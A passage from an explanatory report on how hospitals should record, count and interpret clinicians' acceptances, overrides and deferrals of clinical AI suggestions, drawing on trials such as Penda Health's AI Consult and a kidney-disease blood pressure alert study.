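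There is no agreed standard for testing a policy before clinicians use it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, cites another review that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare and wide differences in how researchers describe them. McCradden and colleagues belong to an international group developing such guidance.

Silent running cannot show how clinicians will respond to the AI, because they do not see its output. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, points out that measuring the effect on decisions and patients requires a study in which clinicians see the output. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore recommends silent running first, then studies with clinicians of overrides, abstention and over-reliance, and then a randomized trial. Rehearsals with invented patients can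 safely come before the silent run, but they are worth repeating afterwards, using mistakes the AI made on the hospital's own patients.

The pilot should be small enough for someone to review each disagreement on the day it happens. Before it starts, the hospital should write down what would stop it, such as a patient being harmed after a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion, or second opinions regularly missing their deadline. It should also write down how often it expects clinicians to accept, override and defer, based on the rehearsals. If nurses override a third of the suggestions in rehearsal and almost none on the ward, they may have stopped checking, or the screen may make overriding too difficult.

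A pilot can show that a policy is workable, but it is usually too small to show that the policy improves patients' health. Penda Health's study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and it was still unclear whether the AI tool helped patients recover. Finding out requires a randomized trial with enough patients to detect a difference in their health as well as in how clinicians respond to the tool.

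## Recording and counting accepted, overridden and deferred suggestions

To compare a pilot with its rehearsals, or one month with the next, a hospital needs a record of each suggestion and how the clinician responded. Clicks on an alert are the easiest part to collect, but they don't show what the clinician would have done without the advice or what she did after closing the alert.

### What a usable record holds

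Each item in the record lets the hospital count something different:

| Item | What the hospital can count with it |
|---|---|
| The clinician's view before the advice | How often she disagreed with the AI, and how often she then switched |
| The suggestion, with the AI's confidence, version and cut-off | Responses at each level of confidence, and before and after an update |
| When the suggestion appeared and when she responded | Suggestions that nobody saw or answered, and the time each response took |
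| The response: accept, partly accept, override, defer or none | The share of each response |
| The direction of an override | Upward and downward overrides separately |
| The reason | Overrides by cause, and "overrides" that are really deferrals |
| The final action, wherever she ordered it | Suggestions that staff carried out, and deferrals that ended in a decision |
| The patient's outcome | Whether the responses were right |

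The clinician's view before seeing the AI suggestion is the hardest item to record. Asking for it takes time, and committing to a view first can make people less willing to accept advice. A hospital could ask for it in a random 10% of cases and report those cases separately, since their override rate may differ from the rest.

Software can fill in most of the other items. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company Altitude for training AI on clinicians' overrides, estimates that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would answer 400 to 600 suggestions a week. At ten seconds per form, 500 suggestions would take about 83 minutes. The proposal recommends that clinicians respond with one or two clicks and that the software find each clinician's alternative among her later orders.

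Official minimums are much shorter than the list above. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme that certifies patient-record software. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must be able to export the intervention, the user, the action taken, any user feedback, the date and the location. This minimum omits the clinician's earlier view, the AI's confidence and the patient's outcome. ONC's later rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes or revises some certification criteria, so a hospital should ask its supplier what the software will still export.

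Deferrals can be lost when two programs exchange data. CDS Hooks, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, governs how decision-support software sends advice to a patient-record system and receives reports of what the clinician did with it. It allows two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden". If the clinician ignores the advice, the record system reports nothing. The working build of version 3.0.0, which includes HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, keeps the same two outcomes but allows extra fields, so a hospital and its supplier could agree on one for deferral.

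### The kidney-disease blood pressure alert

The blood pressure alert mentioned earlier shows how misleading a log of clicks can be. Although the alert follows fixed rules and is not an AI model, the same research group examined the clicks and ran a randomized trial. In *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned primary care clinicians at 15 Boston-area practices to receive the alert or to give their usual care. The trial covered 2,026 patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure.

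The alert appeared when a clinician opened the patient's chart. It recommended starting a blood pressure drug or changing its dose, along with a blood test, and offered an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. It was a hard stop, so the clinician had to accept, pick a reason for overriding, or click "remind me next visit". For clinicians in the usual-care group, the software ran without showing the alert.

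The alert studied in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* fired 1,243 times in a year. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of the firings and deferred 14.6%. That leaves about 26% as acceptances, but this is an estimate because a clinician could place an order and also choose an override reason or a deferral. Clinicians ordered the blood test in 28.2% of firings, so at least 30 or so firings must have been counted twice.

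Clinicians signed only about a third of the orders they placed, so they carried out the test recommendation from within the alert only about 9% of the times it fired. They signed 33% to 39% of the orders to start one of the two main types of drug, but only 12% to 14% of the orders to change the dose of one. They signed none of the orders for specialist consultations.

In the trial, 49.9% of patients in the alert group received a recommended action at the visit, compared with 34.6% under usual care. Clinicians apparently closed the alert and then placed many of the orders elsewhere in the record system, so a count of clicks on the alert would miss them. A manager who saw only that count might reasonably switch the alert off.

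Judging by the usual-care figure, about 35 of every 100 patients would have received a recommended action without the alert, so the alert added about 15 percentage points. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by 14.6 mm Hg in the alert group and 11.7 mm Hg in the usual-care group. About half of the patients in each group reached the blood pressure target, and the small difference between those proportions could be due to chance.

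### Overrides that were plans to wait

Clinicians who overrode the alert chose a reason from a list. In 283 cases they said they would repeat the measurement, in 188 that they would review the chart, and in 179 that they would discuss it with the patient. Together these make up 650 of the 742 overrides. All three are plans to postpone the decision, so a log that used "defer" for postponing would look very different:

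| Response | As the study counted it | With plans to recheck, review or discuss counted as deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 59.6% | 6.5% |
| Partial acceptance (a different dose) | Counted as override | 0.9% |
| Defer | 14.6% | 66.9% |
| Neither override nor defer | About 26% | About 26% |

The right-hand column probably goes too far. The list had no option for disagreeing with the advice, so a clinician who thought it was wrong had to choose "other" or a more polite excuse. Some of the 98 comments clinicians typed were plain disagreements, such as "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) and "home BP excellent". Others objected that the alert appeared before the clinician had seen the patient, such as "Never met him yet. This field is too early". A hospital can separate real plans from excuses by recording whether a new reading or a conversation followed within a set time.

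"Remind me next visit" was the only way to decline without giving a reason. The researchers suggest that some clinicians found the advice useful but had no time for it, and that others may have used the button to avoid giving a reason. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the clinician deferred again at the next visit, and sometimes kept deferring over several visits. The log cannot show which explanation is right, but a hospital could require a reason for deferring and see whether the deferral rate drops.

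Sending the same responses through CDS Hooks would change the override rate again. If the record system reported the 182 deferrals as overrides, the rate would be 74%. If it treated them as ignored advice and reported nothing, overrides would make up 70% of the responses the supplier received. A supplier comparing two hospitals could mistake this difference in coding for a difference between their clinicians.

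### Choosing what to divide by

Even with perfect coding, an override rate depends on which cases the hospital divides by. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 doctors to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Each doctor had to decide whether the image showed a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the doctors saw the same images in a new order, this time with the answer of an AI that was right on 95 of the 100. The study therefore has a before-and-after pair for each of 1,300 readings:

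| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| First answer differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Doctor then rejected the AI's answer | 26 | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| Rejections as a share of disagreements | 34.2% | 16.0% | 20.3% | 20.8% |
| Rejections as a share of all readings | 8.7% | 6.0% | 9.6% | 8.0% |

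The doctors rejected the AI's answer in 20.8% of disagreements but only 8% of all readings. The choice of denominator also affects which group seems most sceptical. Junior residents rejected the AI in a slightly larger share of all readings than professors did, but they had more chances to do so because they initially disagreed with it in 47% of readings, compared with 25% for professors. When their first answers differed from the AI's, professors accepted its answer 65.8% of the time, junior residents 79.7% and senior residents 84.0%.

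The share of disagreements better measures the AI's influence, because a doctor who already agrees with it has nothing to reject. The share of all readings is more useful for planning work, for example if every rejection goes to a colleague. A hospital should publish the two counts behind any rate so readers can calculate the other.

A log without the doctors' first answers would have produced another figure. In 33 readings, a doctor who had first given the same correct answer as the AI gave a wrong one three months later, with the AI's correct answer on the screen. Such a log would have counted these as overrides too, bringing the total to at least 137, or 10.5% of readings.

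Between the two sessions, the doctors corrected 384 wrong answers and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. The 33 readings that went against the AI's advice are among those 46 errors, and the AI is unlikely to have caused them. It may have caused the other 13. Yi and colleagues attribute the 33 to doctors' answers varying from one session to the next. The same variation, along with three more months of experience, probably explains some of the 384 corrections.

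The median reading took 3 seconds in both sessions. A fast acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the doctor did not think, unless the same doctor takes longer over similar cases without the AI.

Hospitals need to calculate downward overrides as a share of suggestions to escalate, and upward overrides as a share of suggestions to hold back. Suppose an AI makes 200 suggestions to escalate and 800 to hold back, and clinicians override 40 of each. Upward and downward overrides each make up 4% of all suggestions, but clinicians rejected 20% of the suggestions to escalate and only 5% of the suggestions to hold back. A hospital with a safety stance would want to know about this difference.

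Repeated alerts raise a similar problem. If a clinician defers an alert at three visits and accepts it at the fourth, the log contains 75% deferrals and 25% acceptances, although the one decision about that patient ended in acceptance. The blood pressure alert fired 1,243 times for 1,029 patients, so its rates per firing can't be compared directly with the trial's rates per patient. Counting deferrals per patient is usually better, because the hospital needs to know how many decisions are still open and for how long.

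### One rate, several causes

Two alerts with the same override rate may need opposite remedies. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals over six months in 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers counted any alert on which staff took no action as overridden, so the override rate included ignored alerts, which CDS Hooks leaves out, and was higher as a result.

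Staff overrode 98% of alerts about suicidal thoughts and 98% of alerts about unverified allergies. A panel of clinicians and technical staff blamed the suicide alert's trigger, which could be a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list rather than the reason for admission. The panel blamed timing for the allergy overrides, because doctors saw the alert when they opened that part of the record before a nurse or pharmacist had finished with it. It explained the 86% override rate for several alerts by saying that regulations required them. The researchers did not test each explanation.

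A sudden rise in overrides can have causes outside the software. In April 2023, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply at the Mayo Clinic, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. But the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, which changed the precautions staff were taking. The alert was also reaching bedside nurses, many of them new, who considered this surveillance the infection-control team's job. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently to that team instead.

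*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) recommends examining not just the override rate but also how many alerts each role receives, whether staff can act on them, how long responses take, and what happens to patients afterwards.

A hospital can narrow down the causes of overrides by comparing the override rate across workloads, times and staff groups. If overrides rise with the number of patients waiting, workload is a likely cause. If nearly everyone overrides an alert at every hour, the alert itself is the first thing to check. If the rate changes on the day of a software update, the hospital should check the cut-off. If overrides are concentrated among new staff, those staff may lack the skill to carry out even good advice.

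### Skill and payment

Singh and colleagues build their proposal around this last possibility. They describe three clinicians who receive the same advice to start a heart failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it, so he overrides the advice and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of suggestions. The log contains two acceptances and an override, but only the experienced doctor's response is good evidence about the advice.

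How a clinic is paid can lead to the same override. If an insurer pays for each service, referring the patient brings in another paid visit, and nobody loses money while the patient waits. If payment depends on the patient's health improving, the delay costs the clinic money. Singh and colleagues doubt that clinicians change their approach from patient to patient according to insurance. They expect payment to influence decisions more slowly, by affecting what an organisation builds, such as pharmacist support for starting new drugs, and what its staff learn to do. Because payment affects skill, the effects of the two are hard to separate, and doing so would require comparing organisations with different contracts.

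They sort overrides into five types:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something that the AI does not | The information the AI receives |
| Judgement | She has the same information and disagrees | Possibly the advice |
| Workflow | She agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | The working conditions |
| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | The AI's information about local rules |
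| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to act on the advice | Training and support |

Clinicians rarely label their overrides by type, so software would have to estimate the type from the alternative they chose, their past responses, their colleagues' responses and any reason they gave.

The mathematical part of the proposal gives each clinician a skill level κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The probability that she prefers her own plan to the AI's is

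σ(β × (value of her plan − value of the AI's plan)), where β = β₀ + β₁κ.

The value of a plan depends on the patient and the payment contract. The function σ is a standard one that turns any number into a probability. If the clinician's plan is better by one unit, she has a 95% chance of preferring it when β is 3 and a 62% chance when β is 0.5. The model thus treats a skilled clinician's choices as more reliable and gives them more weight when the AI learns from them.

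The aim is to prevent what Singh and colleagues call "suppression bias". If 35 of 50 clinicians overrode good advice because they lacked the skill to carry it out, an AI that learned only from the majority's decision, without the reason for it, would stop giving that advice, and patients would lose a useful treatment.

Whether weighting prevents this depends on the weights. In a simplified example, each response is a vote, and skill (κ) is 0.2 for the 35 clinicians who override and 0.9 for the 15 who accept. If a vote counts for 0.1 + 0.9κ, the acceptances win by 13.7 to 9.8 and the AI keeps giving the advice. If it counts for 0.5 + 0.5κ, the overrides win by 21 to 14.3 and the AI stops giving it. Both formulas give skilled clinicians more weight, but they produce opposite results from the same log.

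The method is also circular, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The software rates clinicians as skilled when their choices match its current estimate of good care, then uses the skilled clinicians' choices to update that estimate. A doctor who is right when the software is wrong could receive a low rating and lose influence. Singh and colleagues propose checking the result against patients' outcomes, which requires careful methods because sicker patients may receive different care. Clinicians also cannot show that a piece of advice was useful once the AI stops giving it.

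This framework has no published results yet, though Singh and colleagues say that tests of its predictions are under way. It grew out of work on a single platform. Its override rates are illustrative, such as the example in which experienced doctors override the heart failure advice 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners 80%.

In the eardrum study, junior residents who rejected the AI's answer were right in 8 of 48 cases, compared with 25 of 56 for more senior doctors, which supports giving junior residents' overrides less weight. But professors rejected the AI most often when they disagreed with it, the reverse of the pattern in the illustration. The link between skill and overriding probably differs from task to task, because starting an unfamiliar drug takes a confidence that labelling an image does not.

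A hospital can use the idea without the model by reporting override rates separately for experienced and new staff, and for each type of payment contract. If only new staff override a suggestion, they may need training, but if experienced staff do too, someone should examine the suggestion. Singh and colleagues also propose showing supervisors a dashboard of clinicians' estimated skill. This is riskier, because if staff learn that disagreeing with the software lowers their rating, they have a reason to agree with it, as naviHealth's case managers did.

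## Judging whether the responses were right, and revising the policy

Comparing override rates between groups of staff can show where to look for a problem, but not whether the overrides were right. To judge that, someone has to determine the correct answer for each suggestion and compare it with both the AI's advice and the clinician's response.

### Four outcomes behind one acceptance rate

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 213 outpatient prescriptions at a teaching hospital in China. A language model on the hospital's own server checked each prescription against the drugs' package inserts and raised an alert if it found a problem. Two junior pharmacists then accepted or overrode the alerts. Separately, two senior pharmacists who had not seen the AI's output decided which prescriptions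 were inappropriate, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled their disagreements. They found 62 inappropriate prescriptions. The AI had flagged all 62, plus 15 that were appropriate.

| | AI's alert was right | AI's alert was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist accepted | 61 | 5 | 66 |
| Pharmacist overrode | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 62 | 15 | 77 |

The pharmacists accepted 86% of the alerts overall, including 98% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones. If they had picked 66 alerts at random to accept, their acceptance rate would have been the same, but they would have made about 22 mistakes instead of 6.

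The table also shows that the AI alone would have made 15 errors across the 213 prescriptions. Pharmacists working with the AI corrected ten of them and added one. Pharmacists working without it made 37 errors, mostly by missing inappropriate prescriptions.

An acceptance rate also depends on how common inappropriate prescriptions are. They made up 29% of this sample, which may be more than in many clinics. At 5%, the same AI would raise about 144 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, about 94 of them false. Pharmacists who judged alerts just as well as these two did would then accept about 56% of them, down from 86%, and a manager could mistake that drop for growing distrust of the AI.

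The 33% is imprecise because there were few wrong alerts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. It also depends on the senior pharmacists' verdicts. When they looked again at prescriptions they had passed but the study's reviewers had flagged, they decided that three were inappropriate. The published accuracy figures imply that these were three of the five "wrong" alerts that the pharmacists had accepted. On the revised verdicts, the pharmacists accepted only 2 of 12 wrong alerts. However, the senior pharmacists knew during the second look that someone had flagged these prescriptions, which may have influenced them.

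The study could not test how pharmacists respond when the AI misses a problem, because it missed none of the 62. Review took 1.12 minutes per prescription with the AI and 2.33 without it, partly because pharmacists could concentrate on the flagged prescriptions. Liu and colleagues warn that busy staff may stop examining the others carefully, and they recommend regular audits of prescriptions that the AI did not flag. Reviewing only alerts would not reveal this over-reliance.

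### Measures of reliance, and how to score a deferral

The four-cell table cannot show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A pharmacist who accepts a correct alert may have already spotted the problem. Two published measures address this by using the answer a clinician gives before she sees the AI's advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she ends with the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

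A clinician who always accepts the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, so neither measure means much alone. In the eardrum study, doctors read the same images before and after seeing the AI's answer, and the counts give roughly 85% for relative AI reliance and 70% for relative self-reliance. The 70% estimate is based on fewer than 50 readings because the AI was seldom wrong. Neither measure can be calculated for the prescription study, because a different pharmacist did the unaided review of each prescription.

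For doses and other numerical decisions, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice)/(AI's advice − first choice).

The weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves from an initial plan toward the AI's suggestion. If a doctor plans to give 500 ml of fluid, the AI advises 1,000 ml and the doctor gives 750 ml, the weight is 250/500, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means full acceptance. Unlike a simple acceptance rate, this measure captures partial acceptance, but it is undefined when the doctor's initial plan already matches the advice. An average of 0.5 can mean that every doctor moved halfway, or that half accepted the advice fully and the rest ignored it. The formula doesn't include the correct dose, so a hospital needs to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

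Deferrals do not fit in the four-cell table, but leaving them out would make staff look more decisive than they are. A hospital can give deferrals their own row and later record whether each one ended in acceptance or an override. To judge whether deferring was worthwhile, the clinician also has to note what she would have done if she could not wait.

Suppose clinicians defer 100 decisions. The second opinions prevent 4 missed cases and 10 needless escalations, but cause 2 missed cases and 4 needless escalations. The safety stance counts a missed case as 9 points of harm and a needless escalation as 1, so the second opinions prevent a net 2 × 9 + 6 × 1, or 24 points. If each deferral counts as 0.3 points of harm, the 100 deferrals add 30 points, so they do slightly more harm than good. Any harm a patient suffers while waiting should count against the deferral, even if the eventual decision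 was correct.

### A randomized trial at Penda Health

Right answers matter because they should lead to healthier patients, but few studies have checked whether they do. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

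Penda Health's tool, AI Consult, is not on that list but has now had such a trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The version tested was almost the same as the one in Penda's earlier quality-improvement study. The trial enrolled patients from April to July 2025 and added no incentives to follow the AI's advice.

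Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They did not know which patients' clinicians had used the AI. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians decided which events qualified, and two of them reviewed each event.

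Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The AI group had a slightly higher raw percentage of treatment failures but lower adjusted odds of failure, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics see patients who are more likely to get worse, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the AI. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result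 as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but that decrease appears only in the adjusted odds.

The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect whether treatment failures fell by half, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, roughly 15 times as many as the trial analysed. No single hospital can expect to answer this question using only its own patients.

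Serious harm was rarer still, with 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths across both groups. Reviewers attributed none of them to the AI, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Some of the care did look better. When the panel rated the records of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. But the two groups did not clearly differ in whether they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the long delays in Penda's earlier study did not recur.

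### How clinicians answered 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 of the AI's red alerts, which warn of a serious problem. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The counts in the trial's diagram of these cases make it possible to build a version of the accuracy table:

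| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Clinicians fully followed 20% of the safe advice and 21% of the unsafe advice, but they ignored 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice. Although these comparisons are rough, with only 42 unsafe cases, they suggest that clinicians distinguished good advice from bad much less sharply than the pharmacists did.

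The panel considered the clinicians' responses justified in just 28.4% of cases. This figure depends heavily on how the panel treated partial acceptance:

| Clinician's response | Cases | Panel considered it justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 92% |
| Followed partly | 573 | 15% |
| Not followed | 232 | 8% |

About two-thirds of the unjustified responses were partial acceptances. This group could include both a clinician who took three of the AI's four suggestions and one who took only one. Some omissions may have been dangerous and others trivial. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told Michigan Public that its advice helps about half the time and is seldom wrong when it doesn't help. Advice can therefore be safe and appropriate without being worth acting on. Before Penda changes its policy because of the 28.4%, it would be worth finding out which parts of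 the advice clinicians left out and how much they mattered.

### What a panel of experts can settle

A panel can judge within weeks whether a decision was reasonable given what the record contained at the time. Every case it reviews produces a judgment, whereas treatment failures affected about 1 patient in 50, so a hospital that relied on outcomes alone would wait a long time to learn anything.

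But panels work from records, so if a nurse saw that a patient could barely stand and did not write it down, an override based on that observation will look unjustified. The AI can also change the record. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the higher ratings for diagnosis and treatment may reflect better-written notes rather than better care. This explanation is more plausible because prescribing did not clearly improve.

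The AI's advice may also sway reviewers. The Kenyan panel did not see the AI's output when it classified treatment failures, but it had to read the AI's advice to rate the red alerts. Physicians who have just rated advice as sound may be quick to fault a colleague who did not follow it. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking two reviewers to write down what they would have done before they see the advice or the clinician's response. The reviewers should also not know what happened to the patient, since a bad outcome makes the earlier decision look worse.

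Even a perfect panel can judge only which decision was better on the available evidence, not whether the patient would have recovered anyway. For that, a hospital needs a comparison group, like the one in the trial.

Choosing which cases to review matters as much as choosing the reviewers. Suppose staff accept 900 suggestions and override 100, and a panel reviews 50 of each. The panel finds that the AI was wrong in 5 of the accepted cases and 30 of the overridden ones. Each accepted case in the sample represents 18 cases and each overridden case represents 2, so staff accepted an estimated 90 wrong suggestions and overrode 60, which means they accepted 60% of the wrong suggestions. Using the sample counts without this weighting would give 5 of 35, or 14%. A hospital that reviews only its overrides cannot calculate the percentage of wrong suggestions its staff accepted.

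### Nurses who agree with the AI

A cheaper approach is to compare staff who often agree with the AI with staff who rarely do. Researchers did this in a 2025 NEJM AI study of AI-supported triage at three emergency departments. Nurses who often agreed with the AI had better results than those who rarely did. Three of the researchers also worked on the economic evaluation by Levin and colleagues, which lists them as staff of Danaher Diagnostics.

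A good nurse will usually agree with a good AI even if she never looks at it, because both tend to be right. Suppose a triage decision has two possible answers and the AI is right 90% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 70%, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If neither nurse saw the AI's suggestions, the first would match them in 82% of cases and the second in 66%. The nurse with the higher agreement rate would also have the better results, although the AI influenced neither of them. Better results among nurses who agree more often therefore don't show that the other nurses should agree more.

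The patients may differ too. A nurse in a fast-track area sees more straightforward cases, where it is easy to agree with the AI and outcomes are good, while a nurse who takes the most confusing patients will disagree more and have worse results, however skilled she is.

Randomization can separate these explanations. The department could show the AI's suggestion on randomly chosen shifts and hide it on others, then compare each nurse's decisions with and without it. It could also record nurses' first answers on a sample of patients and see whether those who changed their minds moved toward the right level. If managers instead act on the raw comparison and press nurses to agree with the AI more often, the weaker nurses will start accepting its mistakes along with its correct answers.

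### A falling override rate as the goal

In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) treat a fall in overrides as a success in itself. They report that their method reduced the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29% across 6,689 heart and circulation cases from a Boston hospital's records.

In this study, a language model read old discharge summaries, produced a diagnosis, and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then combined the model's confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one doctors had recorded, and the length of the diagnosis. The researchers counted a case as an override if the total fell below a threshold; no clinician overrode the model. The override rate fell after the researchers adjusted the thresholds and other settings.

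For diagnoses that the model rated as clearly explained, confidence counts for 50% of the total, similarity to the doctors' diagnosis for 30% and length for 20%, and the threshold for acceptance is 0.55. A diagnosis with a confidence score of 0.8, the minimum similarity of 0.1 and a length in the preferred range would total 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.63, so the formula would accept it even though it hardly resembles the doctors' diagnosis. A lower override rate under this rule therefore does not necessarily mean that the accepted diagnoses were right. The formula also could not be used at the bedside as it stands, because it needs the doctors' final diagnosis.

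Some of the printed counts do not match their percentages. For example, the paper gives 99 of 157 as 73.9%, but one of its tables lists 116 overrides in that group, which matches the percentage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model rated its own clarity, and they plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians. Until someone makes that comparison, the 33.29% figure describes a setting in the software and is not evidence of clinicians' trust.

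### Skills that fade with use

A policy that works well at launch can still weaken the skills of the clinicians it depends on. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth after they got used to AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, and it covered only one visual task. Agweyu and colleagues cite it when they warn that long-term reliance on the AI could erode clinicians' skills.

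Clinicians may also learn from an AI tool. In Penda's earlier study, clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts at the first check, possibly because they had learned from previous alerts. Nobody tested whether this would continue without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call for research on which designs encourage clinicians to reason and which discourage it.

Loss of skill among clinicians is hard to see in ordinary monitoring because it can make the AI look better. If clinicians' unaided answers get worse while the AI stays the same, the AI seems to add more. Clinicians would also catch fewer of its errors, so the override rate would fall.

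The remedy is to regularly measure how well staff perform without AI. A hospital could hide the AI's suggestions for a small random share of low-risk cases, or test staff on past cases without AI twice a year. Detecting a fall as large as the one in the colonoscopy study would take about 800 unaided examinations in each period, so a department can monitor its staff as a group but usually not individual doctors. Tests on past cases need fewer people because reviewers can choose difficult cases, but staff may try harder in a test than in normal work.

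Unaided practice also prepares clinicians to work without the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes among its conditions for meaningful oversight that clinicians can continue safely when the system is unavailable. A department that cannot do this cannot safely switch off an AI that starts to fail. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

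### Who keeps watching after launch

An AI's accuracy can change even if the model stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment and how staff code diseases among the causes. It recommends tracking accuracy, calibration, missing data and override rates, with separate results for different patient groups.

Few institutions seem to have assigned anyone to judge whether clinicians responded correctly to AI suggestions and to revise the policy accordingly. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". This conclusion goes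 further than the finding, because a hospital may have oversight that a research paper does not mention. Still, if oversight had been a substantial part of the projects, at least one of the 12 studies would probably have described it.

There is also little agreement on when a hospital should act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which summarizes earlier reviews, says that researchers still need to work out which measurements should trigger action and how to measure over-reliance and loss of skill.

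A hospital can calculate how many wrong acceptances in a month should trigger an investigation. Suppose a panel reviews 50 randomly chosen acceptances each month, and the AI's advice is normally wrong in 5% of them. The panel would expect to find two or three wrong acceptances. It would find six or more by chance in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years, so six is a reasonable threshold. A single serious injury should also trigger an investigation, whatever the monthly count.

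The monitoring also needs to track who receives the AI's advice. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave the AI to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it. The researchers found and corrected the error, but in a hospital with no list of who should have access, a similar error could continue for months.

### From a finding to a change

If staff accept too much wrong advice, the hospital should first check whether the errors have something in common. If they cluster in one kind of patient, it should turn off the AI's suggestions for those patients while the supplier looks for the cause. If they are scattered, it can ask clinicians to record their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion, or require a reason for choosing the less cautious option. Training may help, but it should not be the only change.

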